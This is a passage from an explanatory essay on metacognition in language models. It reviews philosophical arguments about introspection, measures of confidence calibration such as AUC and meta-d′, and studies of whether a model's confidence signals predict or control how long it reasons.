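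This is good evidence that declining a test and reporting confidence use different abilities, though noisy measurements can also produce a correlation near zero. Carruthers and Williams admit that there might be two separate kinds of metacognition, but they see little reason to call the kind used in declining a test metacognition at all. Proust roughly accepts the division into two kinds, since her procedural metacognition needs no concept of mind. She suspects that the word itself encourages the reluctance to apply it more widely, because its Greek prefix makes people expect a thought about a thought.

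### The argument moves to language models

In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova makes a similar case against what she and earlier writers call the *lightweight account* of introspection. The philosophers François Kammerer and Keith Frankish define introspection as a process in which a system represents its current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour. Under this definition, the system doesn't have to be conscious or represent the states as mental. A model that stopped reasoning because of an internal confidence signal could qualify if the signal represented a mental state.

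Zakharova objects that Kammerer and Frankish's definition can't separate introspection from ordinary self-regulation. She describes a smart heating system whose thermostats measure each room, exchange readings, adjust the heating and send updates to the owner's phone. Nobody thinks this system introspects. Kammerer and Frankish can answer that room temperatures aren't mental states. She replies that the mechanism could still be the same in both cases, because their definition doesn't require a system to represent the states as mental. If the readings happened to correlate closely with someone's moods, that person's checking them on a phone could count as introspection.

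The phone example is weaker than the rest of the argument because Kammerer and Frankish already exclude a scientist who works out her own mental states from brain scans. But it does show that they need to explain what they are excluding. A functionalist can also accept that the mechanisms are alike. A heart and a bilge pump may work the same way, but only the heart circulates blood. On the functional view, the signal only needs to track how well the reasoning is going and help direct it. Zakharova can grant this and still deny that it is introspection, which she takes to be a source of self-knowledge.

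Her two other objections are based on requirements beyond monitoring. She argues that introspection needs a subject that persists through it, whereas a chatbot's continuity consists of a record of the conversation that the model rereads at each turn. Introspection also seems to have what philosophers call *immunity to error through misidentification*. I may be wrong about whether I am hungry or just bored, but I can't feel hunger and wonder whether it is somebody else's.

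She applies the point to an experiment by Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan, who asked a language model to judge from text it had just written whether its temperature was high or low. Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. The model was sometimes right, but anyone could make the same inference from the same text, and the model could make it about another model's text. The question "someone has a high temperature, but is it me?" therefore makes sense.

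This counts against methods in which a model scores its own trace as though someone else had written it. It is less clear that it counts against a signal in the activations, which no reader of the trace can see. Zakharova herself notes that someone who feels their arm move doesn't first have to identify themselves as the person who feels it, because that sense normally carries information only about their own body. A state-based controller that receives signals only from its own network might have the same immunity to misidentification because of how it is connected, without representing itself. An experimenter could still plant a foreign signal in the activations, but could in principle do something similar to a human nervous system.

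### Is the dispute only about a word?

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn that researchers who use rich psychological terms in different senses risk talking past one another. Part of this dispute arises because researchers use "metacognition" in different senses. Carruthers advised them to drop the word and speak of executive and metarepresentational processes instead. If everyone did, much of the argument about the gatekeeper would disappear.

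Carruthers and Williams accept that metacognition, as they define it, plays a much smaller part in adult human thinking than most people suppose. *Submetacognition*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, goes further and argues that people seldom or never need to represent their mental states to guide themselves flexibly, because access to their own behaviour is enough. If that is right, requiring such representation excludes most human self-control from metacognition, along with that of the models, and failing to meet this standard would not show that a model controls its reasoning less well than a person does.

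What remains is a difference between two designs, and it has testable consequences. The table compares the state-based and self-representing toy controllers.

| Experiment | State-based controller | Self-representing controller | Same prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it harder questions | Reasons longer | Reasons longer | Yes |
| Let it find a shortcut halfway through | Stops early | Stops early | Yes |
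| Let it decline a question before seeing the answer options | Declines when its estimate is low | Declines when its estimate is low | Yes |
| Give it an estimate labelled as another solver's | Acts on the number | Can disregard the number | No |
| Tell it that its own estimates on geometry run 0.2 too high | Carries on as before until retrained | Can subtract 0.2 and reason longer | No |
| Ask it to bet on its answer for the first time | Needs training to use the estimate this way | Can use the estimate it already has | No |

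The most influential experiments on animal metacognition are of limited help here. Requiring a choice before the test appears can rule out hesitation as the cue, and new stimuli can rule out a memorized list, but a controller that uses its internal states without representing them would pass both checks. Even if steering the confidence signal shortened the reasoning trace, that result would fit both this design and one that represents its own states.

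The later tests also need controls. A model told that its geometry estimates are too high might learn "reason longer on geometry" from the instruction. Telling it that a different model's estimates are too high would check for this, because only a correction to its own estimates should change how long it reasons. A designer could also patch the state-based controller, first with a label for the source of each estimate and then with a connection to the part that places bets. With enough patches, it would pass every test in the table. It would be hard to say which patch had turned its estimate into a representation of itself, so self-representation may well come in degrees.

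A model may also represent its own confidence without using it to decide when to stop. The adults in Nicholson's experiment could report their confidence, but their reports were almost unrelated to how well they declined. Researchers could test for the same separation in a language model by disabling the part of its activations that produces its confidence reports. If the model still stopped at the right moments, it would have self-representation and state-based control, but not self-representing control.

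## Is the signal about the system itself or only about the question?

A system can represent a confidence signal as being about itself only if the signal depends on the system. When a model reasons for 3,000 tokens about an olympiad problem, it may be responding to signs that the problem is hard for anyone, which Microsoft's router could also detect. On the metacognitive reading, it is responding to its own risk of failing. General difficulty and the model's own risk are hard to tell apart because the model will usually fail on problems that most solvers fail on. They differ when a model has unusual strengths or gaps, such as when its training data included a full solution to the olympiad problem. The problem is then still hard for others but not for the model.

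### Calibration and discrimination

To measure monitoring, researchers usually collect a confidence rating with each answer and check which answers were right. In *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, Steyvers and Peters (2025) distinguish two properties of such ratings. Confidence is *calibrated* if it matches the success rate, so that about 75% of the answers given with 75% confidence are right. It *discriminates* if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

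*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) uses two example models to distinguish calibration from the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Model A assigns 90% confidence to every answer and gets 90% right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to pick out the wrong answers. Model B assigns 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong, and its accuracy is 80%. Its average confidence is 88%, so it is overconfident, but its ratings separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. A controller that sets reasoning depth needs a signal like model B's, because model A's confidence is the same for every question and so can't guide how much reasoning each one gets.

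A common measure of discrimination is the *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 means confidence carries no information, and 1 means it separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Steyvers and Peters report 0.778 for GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions. But the AUC tends to rise when the task gets easier, even if the model uses its evidence no better than before.

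Psychologists correct for this with *meta-d′*, a measure from signal detection theory. For a task with two possible answers, the theory first measures how well someone tells the two cases apart:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Suppose a model labels sentences as positive or negative. It labels 84% of the positive sentences positive (the hit rate) and 16% of the negative sentences positive (the false-alarm rate). The two z values are about 1 and −1, so their difference, d′, is about 2.

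An ideal observer would base its confidence on the same evidence as its answers. If its d′ were 2 and it gave high confidence to 59% of its right answers, it would give high confidence to only 14% of its wrong ones. Suppose our model, whose d′ is also 2, gives high confidence to 59% of its right answers but 31% of its wrong ones. An ideal observer would produce that pattern if its d′ were only 1.2, so the model's meta-d′ is 1.2. The ratio meta-d′/d′, or *M-ratio*, is 0.6, so the confidence ratings reflect only part of the evidence behind the answers. The ratio can exceed 1 if the model gets more information after it has answered.

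*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied the measure to three models from 2025. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5 on at least 10,000 sentences per task. Each cell gives d′, then the M-ratio, then the AUC.

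| Task | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Mistral-Medium-2508 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | 3.24, 0.86, 0.87 | 3.24, 0.69, 0.80 | 3.27, 0.90, 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | 2.31, 0.87, 0.73 | 2.52, 0.65, 0.63 | 2.30, 0.77, 0.67 |
| Missing "the" | 2.84, 0.83, 0.77 | 1.26, 0.71, 0.57 | 1.24, 0.69, 0.55 |

GPT-5's AUC falls from 0.87 on the first task to 0.73 on the second, but its M-ratio barely changes, so the second task was harder and GPT-5 used its evidence about equally well on both. The two measures can also rank models in opposite orders. DeepSeek has a higher AUC on the first task than Mistral has on the second, but a lower M-ratio.

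The M-ratio is well defined only for tasks with two possible answers, but the first version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* applied it to open-ended trivia questions. It reported a ratio of 0.85 for Mistral-7B and 1.05 for Gemma-2-9B. Cacioli withdrew these figures in July 2026. Without a choice between two fixed answers, d′ and meta-d′ both come from the same table of confidence and correctness, so their ratio is close to 1 however well the model monitors itself.

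Cacioli now uses a measure that works for any task:

I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

The denominator, H, is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right, and the numerator, I, is how much of that uncertainty the confidence signal removes. A useless signal scores 0. Cacioli took confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens of its own answer. Stated confidence ratings are coarse. Cacioli reports that *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that over 78% of responses on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three round numbers.

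On trivia questions, the score was 0.30 for the base version of Llama-3-8B, 0.26 for its instruction-tuned version, 0.21 for Mistral-7B and 0.15 for Gemma-2-9B, even though Gemma was the most accurate. Keeping only the most confident half of each model's answers raised accuracy from 48% to 74% for the base Llama and from 63% to 80% for Gemma. These are small models, and the ranking may still change. Cacioli's earlier scoring program had missed 53% of one model's correct answers, and correcting it overturned his finding that more accurate models had less informative confidence. He warns that some errors remain.

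A system can do well on all of these measures without monitoring itself. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and a model gets 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones right. An observer who has never seen the model can reach an AUC of 0.77 by giving high confidence to the easy questions and low confidence to the hard ones. That is about the same AUC as GPT-3.5 reached with its own confidence. Servajean and Servajean therefore make no claim about whether their models monitor themselves or only mimic people who do.

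### Can an outsider predict a model's success as well as the model can?

If a model has knowledge specific to itself, it should predict its own success better than an outsider with the same information. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) tested this by training Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict which exam questions each model had answered correctly. Qwen predicted Llama's successes better than Llama did. Qwen may have known more of the answers, so the researchers also removed the responses and had the models predict success from the questions alone. They again found little sign that a model had special knowledge of itself.

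Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, ran the broadest test of this kind. They define individuated metacognition as a model's ability to judge, question by question and without attempting the task, what it in particular can do. The judgment has to go beyond any signal that models share. They tested 20 models, including Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on six benchmarks covering general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific code. Before attempting each question, the models said yes or no to whether they could solve it.

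On the factual benchmarks, the models largely agreed about which questions were hard. A single factor accounted for about 55% of the variation in confidence on general-knowledge questions, and the models differed mainly in how hard a question had to seem before they answered no. This shared estimate of difficulty was not very accurate. Its correlation with a similar factor in the models' actual performance was 0.59, and fell to 0.23 when Moran and Whiting removed the questions on which nearly all models agreed or nearly all performed alike.

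Moran and Whiting then compared the models in pairs. If Claude predicts that it will answer a question correctly and Gemini predicts that it won't, and both predictions reflect the models' own abilities, Claude should do better on it. They measured how well differences in predictions matched differences in results with Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when there is no relation. The average was 0.037 on general knowledge, 0.025 on olympiad mathematics and 0.072 on another set of mathematics problems. Differences in overall accuracy partly explain even these small values, because a model that always predicts failure and always fails will look self-aware when paired with a strong one. Among pairs with similar accuracy, the relation disappeared on every benchmark except the second set of mathematics problems.

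On that benchmark, the effect came from pairs of a reasoning model and a non-reasoning model, which had a median τ of 0.129. The reasoning models had often solved the problem in their traces before they said whether they could solve it. Moran and Whiting treat this as a confound because they wanted a judgment made without trying the problem. For reasoning depth, though, this case is the most interesting one, because a model that tries a problem and then judges its chances by how the attempt went is using information about its own processing, as a state-based controller does. Their results therefore count against a feeling of knowing before work starts, but they don't show whether a model monitors its work after it starts.

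Moran and Whiting also asked a typical model the same yes-or-no question 20 times and used the share of yes answers as its confidence. In six of seven comparisons, the average judgment of all the models predicted that model's success better than its own did. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, the AUC was 0.62 using its own answers and 0.75 using the consensus. The comparison gives the consensus an advantage because averaging over many models removes noise. A model's own answers could still contain private information. To find out, researchers would have to check whether adding those answers to the consensus improves the prediction.

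Evidence about other kinds of self-knowledge is mixed. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted their own behaviour. When they read a record of their past behaviour, their predictions correlated at 0.19 with what they did, while predictions by an outside model that read the same record correlated at 0.28. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), by contrast, a model's explanation of its own answer helped others predict its later behaviour more than a different model's explanation did, even when the other model was stronger. But knowing why one gave an answer is different from knowing whether the answer is right, so this advantage may not extend to confidence.

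### Games that reward self-knowledge

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Christopher Ackerman, 2025; not the psychologist behind the diminishing criterion model) adapts experiments in which animals can decline a hard trial. In its Delegate Game, a model either answers a difficult question or passes it to a teammate whose past performance it has seen, without having to say how confident it is. To maximize the team's score, the model should delegate the questions it is likely to get wrong.

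Ackerman had already tested each model on the same questions. He measured how strongly its earlier success predicted its decision to answer, after removing the effect of surface features such as topic, length and human-rated difficulty. Many models showed a real effect, which tended to be larger in newer models, but the partial correlation never rose above 0.3 (out of a maximum of 1) across 17 models and four sets of questions. When he replaced earlier success with the spread of the model's token probabilities, a more direct sign of its uncertainty, the highest correlation was nearly 0.5.

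The models also relied on misleading cues. Nearly 30% of the question features that predicted delegation were associated with questions the model was better at. Several models, for example, delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they did better than average on those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what the better player would have achieved alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the question sets.

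Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate the particular answer it would give. The model sees a question again, is told that its earlier answer, which it can't see, was wrong, and has to give a different one. In the baseline, the model is told instead that its earlier answer was lost. Many models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, but at best only about half as much as they should have. For GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, Ackerman found evidence on two sets of questions against the alternative explanations that the models were choosing at random, picking implausible options or adding noise.

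Ackerman's positive result and Moran and Whiting's negative one can both be right. Ackerman controlled for how hard a question is for people, as far as his measures captured it, but not for how hard it is for language models in general. A model that had learned which kinds of question language models tend to get wrong could do fairly well in the Delegate Game without using any information specific to itself. Moran and Whiting found this kind of shared information. Adding other models' success rates to Ackerman's controls would test whether such information also explains his results.

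The two studies also measure different abilities. Moran and Whiting asked models to state their confidence, while Ackerman gave them a decision in which confidence was useful. In Nicholson's experiment with people, the two abilities were almost unrelated.

### Can a model report on its own activations?

Other researchers test self-knowledge by asking models about their activations, a method borrowed from *neurofeedback*, in which people watch a live measurement of their brain activity and learn to change it. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, used this method to test which directions in a model's activations the model can report and shift. The model is given example sentences with labels computed from its own activations along one direction. It then has to predict the label of a new sentence, or move its activations towards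 a given label. Models did better when they had more examples, when the direction had a clear meaning, and when it accounted for more of the variation in the activations. They could monitor only a small part of their activations, so a probe might find a confidence signal that the model can't report. The paper leaves confidence judgments to future work.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that models can succeed at the reporting task without access to their own states. If a direction tracks how positive a sentence is, a model can predict the label just by judging the sentence. They trained simple classifiers on the input alone, and these predicted the labels as well as the models did. In a version of the task where the meaning of the sentences no longer helped, the models performed closer to chance.

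Singh and colleagues found a similar problem with experiments in which researchers steer a model's activations and ask whether it notices an injected thought. Three open-weight models could not reliably distinguish such an intervention from an odd change to the prompt, and may only have detected that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models used in the original experiment, so that result might still hold for those models.

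*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), one of the studies Singh and colleagues criticize, also includes an experiment that changed the model's internal state directly. The model's report changed as well, though it should have stayed the same if the model relied only on surface patterns in the text. Singh and colleagues' general reply to such evidence is that everything a language model does depends on its activations, including judging whether a film review is positive, and nobody calls that introspection. To count something as introspection, they require a separate process that takes a representation of the model's own computation as its input. If only that process failed, the model would still give right answers but with the wrong confidence. This requirement is close to Carruthers's, that a metacognitive process be about another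 process.

The evidence that models can shift their activations faces similar doubts. In *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), four open-weight models took a stricter version of the test and showed significant effects in only some settings. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) explains that a model can succeed without any access to its own activations, by learning from the feedback which sentences score well and then writing more of them. A model controls its activations only if it uses access to them to choose its sentences, or if it changes how it processes a sentence regardless of who wrote it.

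Li and colleagues therefore disagree with Singh and colleagues mainly about how to explain the models' success on the reporting task. Neither study measures whether a model can detect when it is likely to fail, which is what Ackerman and Moran and Whiting tested. Still, Singh and colleagues set a condition that is useful for reasoning depth, which is that the signal must carry information that nobody could recover from the input alone.

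### Doubt learned from human text

A language model can express doubt without any monitoring. In its training text, people write "I'm not sure" or "wait, let me check that" more often about some subjects than others, and a model that learns to continue such text also learns where people hedge. It may then express doubt about an obscure historical date because people who write about such dates are often unsure, even if it gets the date right every time. Its hedging would follow human uncertainty, and anyone who knew the subject well could predict it from the question.

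Ackerman designed his games to avoid this problem by scoring a model's choices rather than what it says about itself. The games reduce the influence of imitation but don't remove it. Models that declined to answer numerical questions they were good at may have been doing what a typical person would do. When Ackerman let Claude Opus 4.1 explain its decisions, the explanations often contradicted one another, which suggests that they weren't based on a real signal.

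Training can also remove expressions of doubt. Steyvers and Peters note that developers tune models to match human preferences and people tend to prefer answers without hedging. Moran and Whiting add that reinforcement learning does not encourage a model to express uncertainty when mistakes are not penalized. A model that never expresses doubt may therefore still have an internal signal of it.

The words in a reasoning trace can contain information missing from the model's final judgment. Moran and Whiting trained a simple classifier to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. It used features of the question and of the text the model wrote while judging its own confidence, such as counts of "maybe", "wait" and "stuck". The table compares its AUC with that of a version given only the question, and with the model's yes-or-no judgments over 20 attempts.

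| Benchmark and model | Model's own judgment | Classifier, question only | Classifier, question and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law, Gemini Flash | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Mathematics, GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Mixed exam questions, GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Scientific code, Llama 3.1-70B | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Olympiad mathematics, Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| General knowledge, GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

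In five of the six rows, the reasoning text improved the prediction, so the wording of these traces reflected more than the surface features the classifier could detect in the question. This is some evidence against pure imitation but weak evidence for monitoring, because a better classifier might have found the same information in the question. The classifier also learned from examples marked right or wrong, which the model did not have when it judged itself.

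### Changing the system and keeping the question

An experiment could separate self-specific signals from shared difficulty by keeping the questions fixed and changing how well the system can answer them. Researchers could train the model on facts the questions require, degrade it by adding noise to its weights, or take away a tool such as a calculator. They would measure the model's success rate and reasoning depth on each question before and after the change. A predictor that reads only the question has to give the same forecast both times, so if the model's depth changes with its success rate, its controller must be using information about the system.

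We can derive clear predictions from the toy controllers. This example uses the earlier olympiad problem, again with invented numbers, and assumes that the system's estimate of success stays accurate after each change.

| Change to the system | Estimate at the start | Rise per 100 tokens | Question-based | State-based | Self-representing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.04 | 1,800 tokens | 1,800 tokens | 1,800 tokens |
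| It learns a theorem that the problem needs | 0.50 | 0.04 | 1,800 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
| Noise degrades its weights | 0.18 | 0.02 | 1,800 tokens | 3,600 tokens | 3,600 tokens |
| Its calculator stops working | 0.10 | 0.04 | 1,800 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens |

Only the state-based and self-representing controllers adjust, and both adjust by the same amount, so telling them apart still requires a test of whose estimate the number is.

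With a real model, the change has to affect some questions more than others. Damage to the weights might make a model repeat itself and so lengthen every trace, which would look like a response to lower competence. Researchers could avoid this by training two copies of a model, copy 1 on facts about topic A and copy 2 on facts about topic B, and then calculating

self-specific effect = (copy 1's depth on B − copy 1's depth on A) − (copy 2's depth on B − copy 2's depth on A)

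If the only difference is that topic B is harder, both copies reason longer on it by the same amount and the effect is zero. If each copy uses 600 tokens on the topic it has studied and 1,000 on the other, the effect is 400 − (−400), or 800 tokens. The copies should be trained on facts rather than practice questions with reasoning, because practice could teach a controller that relies only on the question to use a different number of tokens for that topic.

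Another possible explanation is that a copy trained on a lot of text about topic A reasons less about it because the names are familiar, whether or not it learned anything useful. Researchers could test this by training a third copy on text that mentions the same names but leaves out the facts. If its reasoning traces also get shorter while its success rate stays the same, the controller is responding to familiarity. Familiarity is still a fact about the system, but it poorly predicts whether the system will succeed.

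Removing a model's calculator is a hard test to interpret. If the prompt lists the available tools, an outside predictor could also detect the change there, so it has to see the whole prompt. A model without a calculator may also write out its multiplication, which lengthens the trace even if the model isn't monitoring itself. Removing a fact is a better test, provided the model can still follow the same steps without it.

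Lower competence doesn't always call for more reasoning. If the damage makes a problem too hard for the model to solve, a controller that stops when progress stalls, or one that weighs the value of further computation, should stop sooner. To work out whether a well-informed controller would continue or stop, researchers would need to force the model to stop at several fixed lengths, before and after the damage, and measure how much each extra stretch of reasoning helps.

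A positive result would be stronger evidence than a negative one, because degrading a model can damage its monitoring as well as its problem-solving, and an inaccurate signal may still be about the system. In a related case, *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) uses the M-ratio to assess how well confidence tracks correctness in quantised models. Quantisation stores a network's weights at lower precision, which can degrade the network. Researchers running the test described here would also have to record how long the model reasons.

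The result may also depend on when the model makes its judgment. If Moran and Whiting are right, a model that has lost a fact will probably still answer yes when asked in advance whether it can solve the problem, because the question looks no harder. It could detect the loss only when it tried to use the fact. Its advance judgment would then reflect only the question, while its reasoning depth could still depend on the model itself.

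## Do signals of confidence and progress cause the system to continue or stop?

A model can have an accurate confidence signal and never use it, like the spy in Nelson and Narens's account. Neither a high M-ratio nor a successful linear probe rules this out. The signal counts as monitoring only if the process that continues or stops the reasoning responds to it. Researchers can look for that response by checking whether a model's stopping follows its confidence, or by changing the confidence to see whether the stopping changes too.

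### A length planned before the first token

The most direct evidence about what controls reasoning depth comes from Sheng, Zhang and colleagues' *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025). They studied open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen family. They recorded each model's activations just before it began reasoning about each of a large set of competition mathematics problems, and trained a linear probe to predict from these how many reasoning tokens would follow. In one model, the predictions correlated with the actual lengths at 0.84, accounting for about 70% of the variation. The correlation passed 0.8 in models of several sizes, and later layers gave better predictions than earlier ones.

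Predictable length is not necessarily planned length. Anyone who sees two long numbers can predict that multiplying them by hand will take a while, but the numbers don't contain a plan. Sheng and colleagues therefore also tried to change the length. The problems came in five levels of difficulty, so they calculated

difficulty vector = mean activations on harder problems − mean activations on level 1 problems

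for each of the four harder levels. The four vectors pointed in almost the same direction, and the vector was longer for harder levels, roughly in proportion to the extra tokens the model used. They averaged the four and added the result to the activations, multiplied by a number between −0.2 and 0.2.

Subtracting the vector shortened the reasoning traces and adding it lengthened them, while the final answer stayed about the same length. Shortening the traces generally lowered accuracy. Adding a moderate amount of the vector raised average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems by 0.5 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on the model. Sheng and colleagues traced part of the mechanism to the end-of-reasoning token, whose score rose when they subtracted the vector and fell when they added it. The vector affected this token much more than it affected randomly chosen tokens or the token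 that ends the whole output.

So a direction in these models' activations affects when the reasoning ends. But the vector is the difference between activations on hard and easy questions, and adding it may make the rest of the network process a question as if it were harder. The question-based toy controller would react in the same way. If someone raised its difficulty score for the word problem from 4 to 5, it would use 1,000 tokens instead of 800, even though it had no new information about its own work. Sheng and colleagues did find that the probe predicted longer traces when they altered ordinary questions to provoke overthinking, so it detects more than the original question's difficulty. Even so, all the information it uses comes from the prompt.

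The probe also can't predict how runs on the same question will differ in length, because it reads activations from before the first reasoning token, and these depend only on the prompt. In the earlier example of a problem with a shortcut, half the runs finish after 600 tokens and the other half need 1,800. The best single prediction is 1,200, which is wrong by 600 every time. Whatever makes some runs shorter must arise during the run.

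A depth planned in advance is therefore closer to an ease-of-learning judgment, which a student uses to make her first plan. It is not feedback from ongoing work. A student may revise her plan as she works, and a model might too, but the experiment doesn't test for that.

### Signals that seem to go unused

A long trace often reaches several candidate answers before the final one, so the system has something to respond to while it works. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) divided traces at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which often mark a new attempt. They had another language model mark each candidate answer as right or wrong, then trained a small probe to predict the mark from the reasoning model's activations at the end of the attempt.

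In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on R1's reasoning traces, the probe reached an AUC of 0.84 on competition mathematics and 0.67 on logic puzzles. It could partly predict whether an answer would be right before the model had written it. But the signal doesn't seem fully general, since a probe trained on grade-school mathematics scored only 0.56 on the logic puzzles, which is close to chance.

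Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to end the reasoning. Their software took the first candidate answer whose score passed a threshold and discarded the rest of the trace.

| Rule for ending the trace | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own stopping | 88.6% | None |
| Probe score above 0.90 | 88.6% | 19% |
| Probe score above 0.85 | 88.2% | 24% |

At the same token count, using the probe to decide when to stop gave an accuracy of 87.4%, compared with about 82.5% for stopping after a fixed number of candidate answers. This comparison covers only one model and one set of problems.

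Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models encode whether an answer is correct but fail to exploit this information efficiently. Their result supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show that the models ignore the information altogether. A model could be stopping only when its confidence passes a very high threshold. This model would have little reason to adopt a lower one, since it learned by imitating traces from R1, whose training did not penalize length. Without such a penalty, even 0.4 percentage points of accuracy justify generating the 24% of tokens that the probe would have saved. To see whether the model uses the signal at all, researchers could compare candidate answers at the same stage of different traces and check whether the model stops more often after those with high probe scores.

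In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) measured the apparent waste differently. They made the model give a trial answer after each step of a finished trace, then found the first step where the trial answer matched the model's final answer. Across five open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, 41 to 52% of the reasoning tokens came after that step.

Not all of that share is waste. Researchers can identify the first step whose trial answer matches the final answer only in hindsight, and the definition doesn't require that answer to be right or the model to have settled on it. If the trial answers are 12, 15, 15, 12 and the final answer is 12, everything after the first step counts as redundant, even though the trial answer changed twice. The model also gave trial answers only because the software forced it to.

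Further analyses by Min and colleagues show that stopping early on confidence alone would be risky. They applied two simple rules to the same traces. One stops when the model assigns a high enough probability to its trial answer, and the other stops after three identical trial answers in a row.

| Stopping rule | Stops at a wrong answer | Of those, full trace ends with the right answer |
|---|---|---|
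| Trial answer's probability above 0.95 | 44% | 42% |
| Three identical trial answers in a row | 64% | 55% |

Multiplying the two figures in the first row suggests that nearly a fifth of the confident exits would have stopped the model before it reached a correct answer. It may therefore be sensible for a model to keep reasoning when its trial answer has a probability of 0.95. Zhang and colleagues got better results partly because they trained their probe on marked answers and tested it on easier problems. In Min and colleagues' analysis, the confidence rule was wrong 28% of the time on the comparable set and 61% of the time on one set of harder competition problems.

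Progress may be a better guide than confidence. Min and colleagues built a stopping method that uses a small separate model to detect when a reasoning step mostly repeats the one before it. Before ending the trace at such a step, the software also checks that the trial answers are confident and stable. This cut token use by 26% on average without lowering overall accuracy. The method resembles Metcalfe and Kornell's rule for human learners, who stop when they are no longer making progress. The small model could detect the repetition from the text, so the reasoning models' own traces contained evidence of stalled progress, but the models often continued anyway.

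### Stated confidence and the length of the trace

A model might also be able to state its confidence but fail to act on it. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (Cao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 100 reasoning problems. Each model rated its confidence from 0 to 1 before attempting a problem and again after answering. In most of the models, accuracy rose with confidence, and this pattern was usually clearer for the second rating.

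The relationship between confidence and reasoning length varied across models. When they were confident, the Anthropic models often reasoned for less time, while several open-weight models reasoned for longer. Cao and colleagues conclude that the models have usable signals but don't reliably act on them.

This is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. The comparison was between the most and least confident 30% of answers, so each group held only 30 problems per model. The second rating came after the reasoning, so it can't have controlled how long that reasoning was. More importantly, good control doesn't always require more reasoning when confidence is low. The best policy in the earlier table of fixed allotments gives up early on nearly hopeless questions. One of the nine models, Trinity, solved just 4% of the problems. For a model like that, most low-confidence problems are hopeless,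 and it should reserve longer reasoning for the ones it has some chance of solving. Strong and weak models could therefore show different patterns even if they all used their confidence well.

Cao and colleagues then built an external controller that acts on the ratings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rates its confidence, solves the problem and rates its confidence again. A small classifier, fitted to Sonnet's results on the first 100 problems, uses both ratings to decide whether to accept the answer or have Sonnet try again. On each new attempt, Sonnet sees its earlier answers, its confidence in each and its reasons for that confidence, but not how it worked the answers out. After several attempts, another call to a model picks the best. Over 1,859 questions on science, programming and images, accuracy rose from 48.3% to 56.9%, with an average of 2.4 attempts per question. A method that always made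 four attempts and had a model choose among them reached 53.7% and cost almost twice as much.

That comparison suggests that confidence helped decide when to continue. A smaller test on 100 questions is less clear. A single attempt scored 44.0%, the full controller 47.0%, and a version that made the same number of attempts but chose at random when to retry 45.7%. The confidence signal added about 1.3 percentage points, or roughly one question. With so few questions, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so we can't tell how much of the larger gain came from confidence and how much from trying again and choosing well.

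Sonnet's confidence also varied far more between problems than between attempts at the same problem. The standard deviation was 0.270 across problems, while the median standard deviation within a problem was 0.048. Picking the attempt with the highest confidence gave no improvement over a single attempt. The stated ratings thus seem to reflect the problem much more than how a particular attempt went, though part of this may be an artefact, since Sonnet could see its earlier ratings when it gave new ones. If the ratings do mostly describe the problem, they would give a controller inside the model little information about whether a particular run has succeeded.

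### Confidence and declining to answer

All of this evidence compares confidence with stopping without changing the confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) does change it, in a four-phase experiment. The models there decide whether to answer a question or abstain, rather than when to stop reasoning, and they respond immediately, without a reasoning trace.

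In the first, models answered 1,000 four-option factual questions and could not abstain. The researchers measured confidence by the probability a model gave to its chosen option, adjusted to match the model's accuracy on other questions. They also asked each model separately how likely its answer was to be right. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right.

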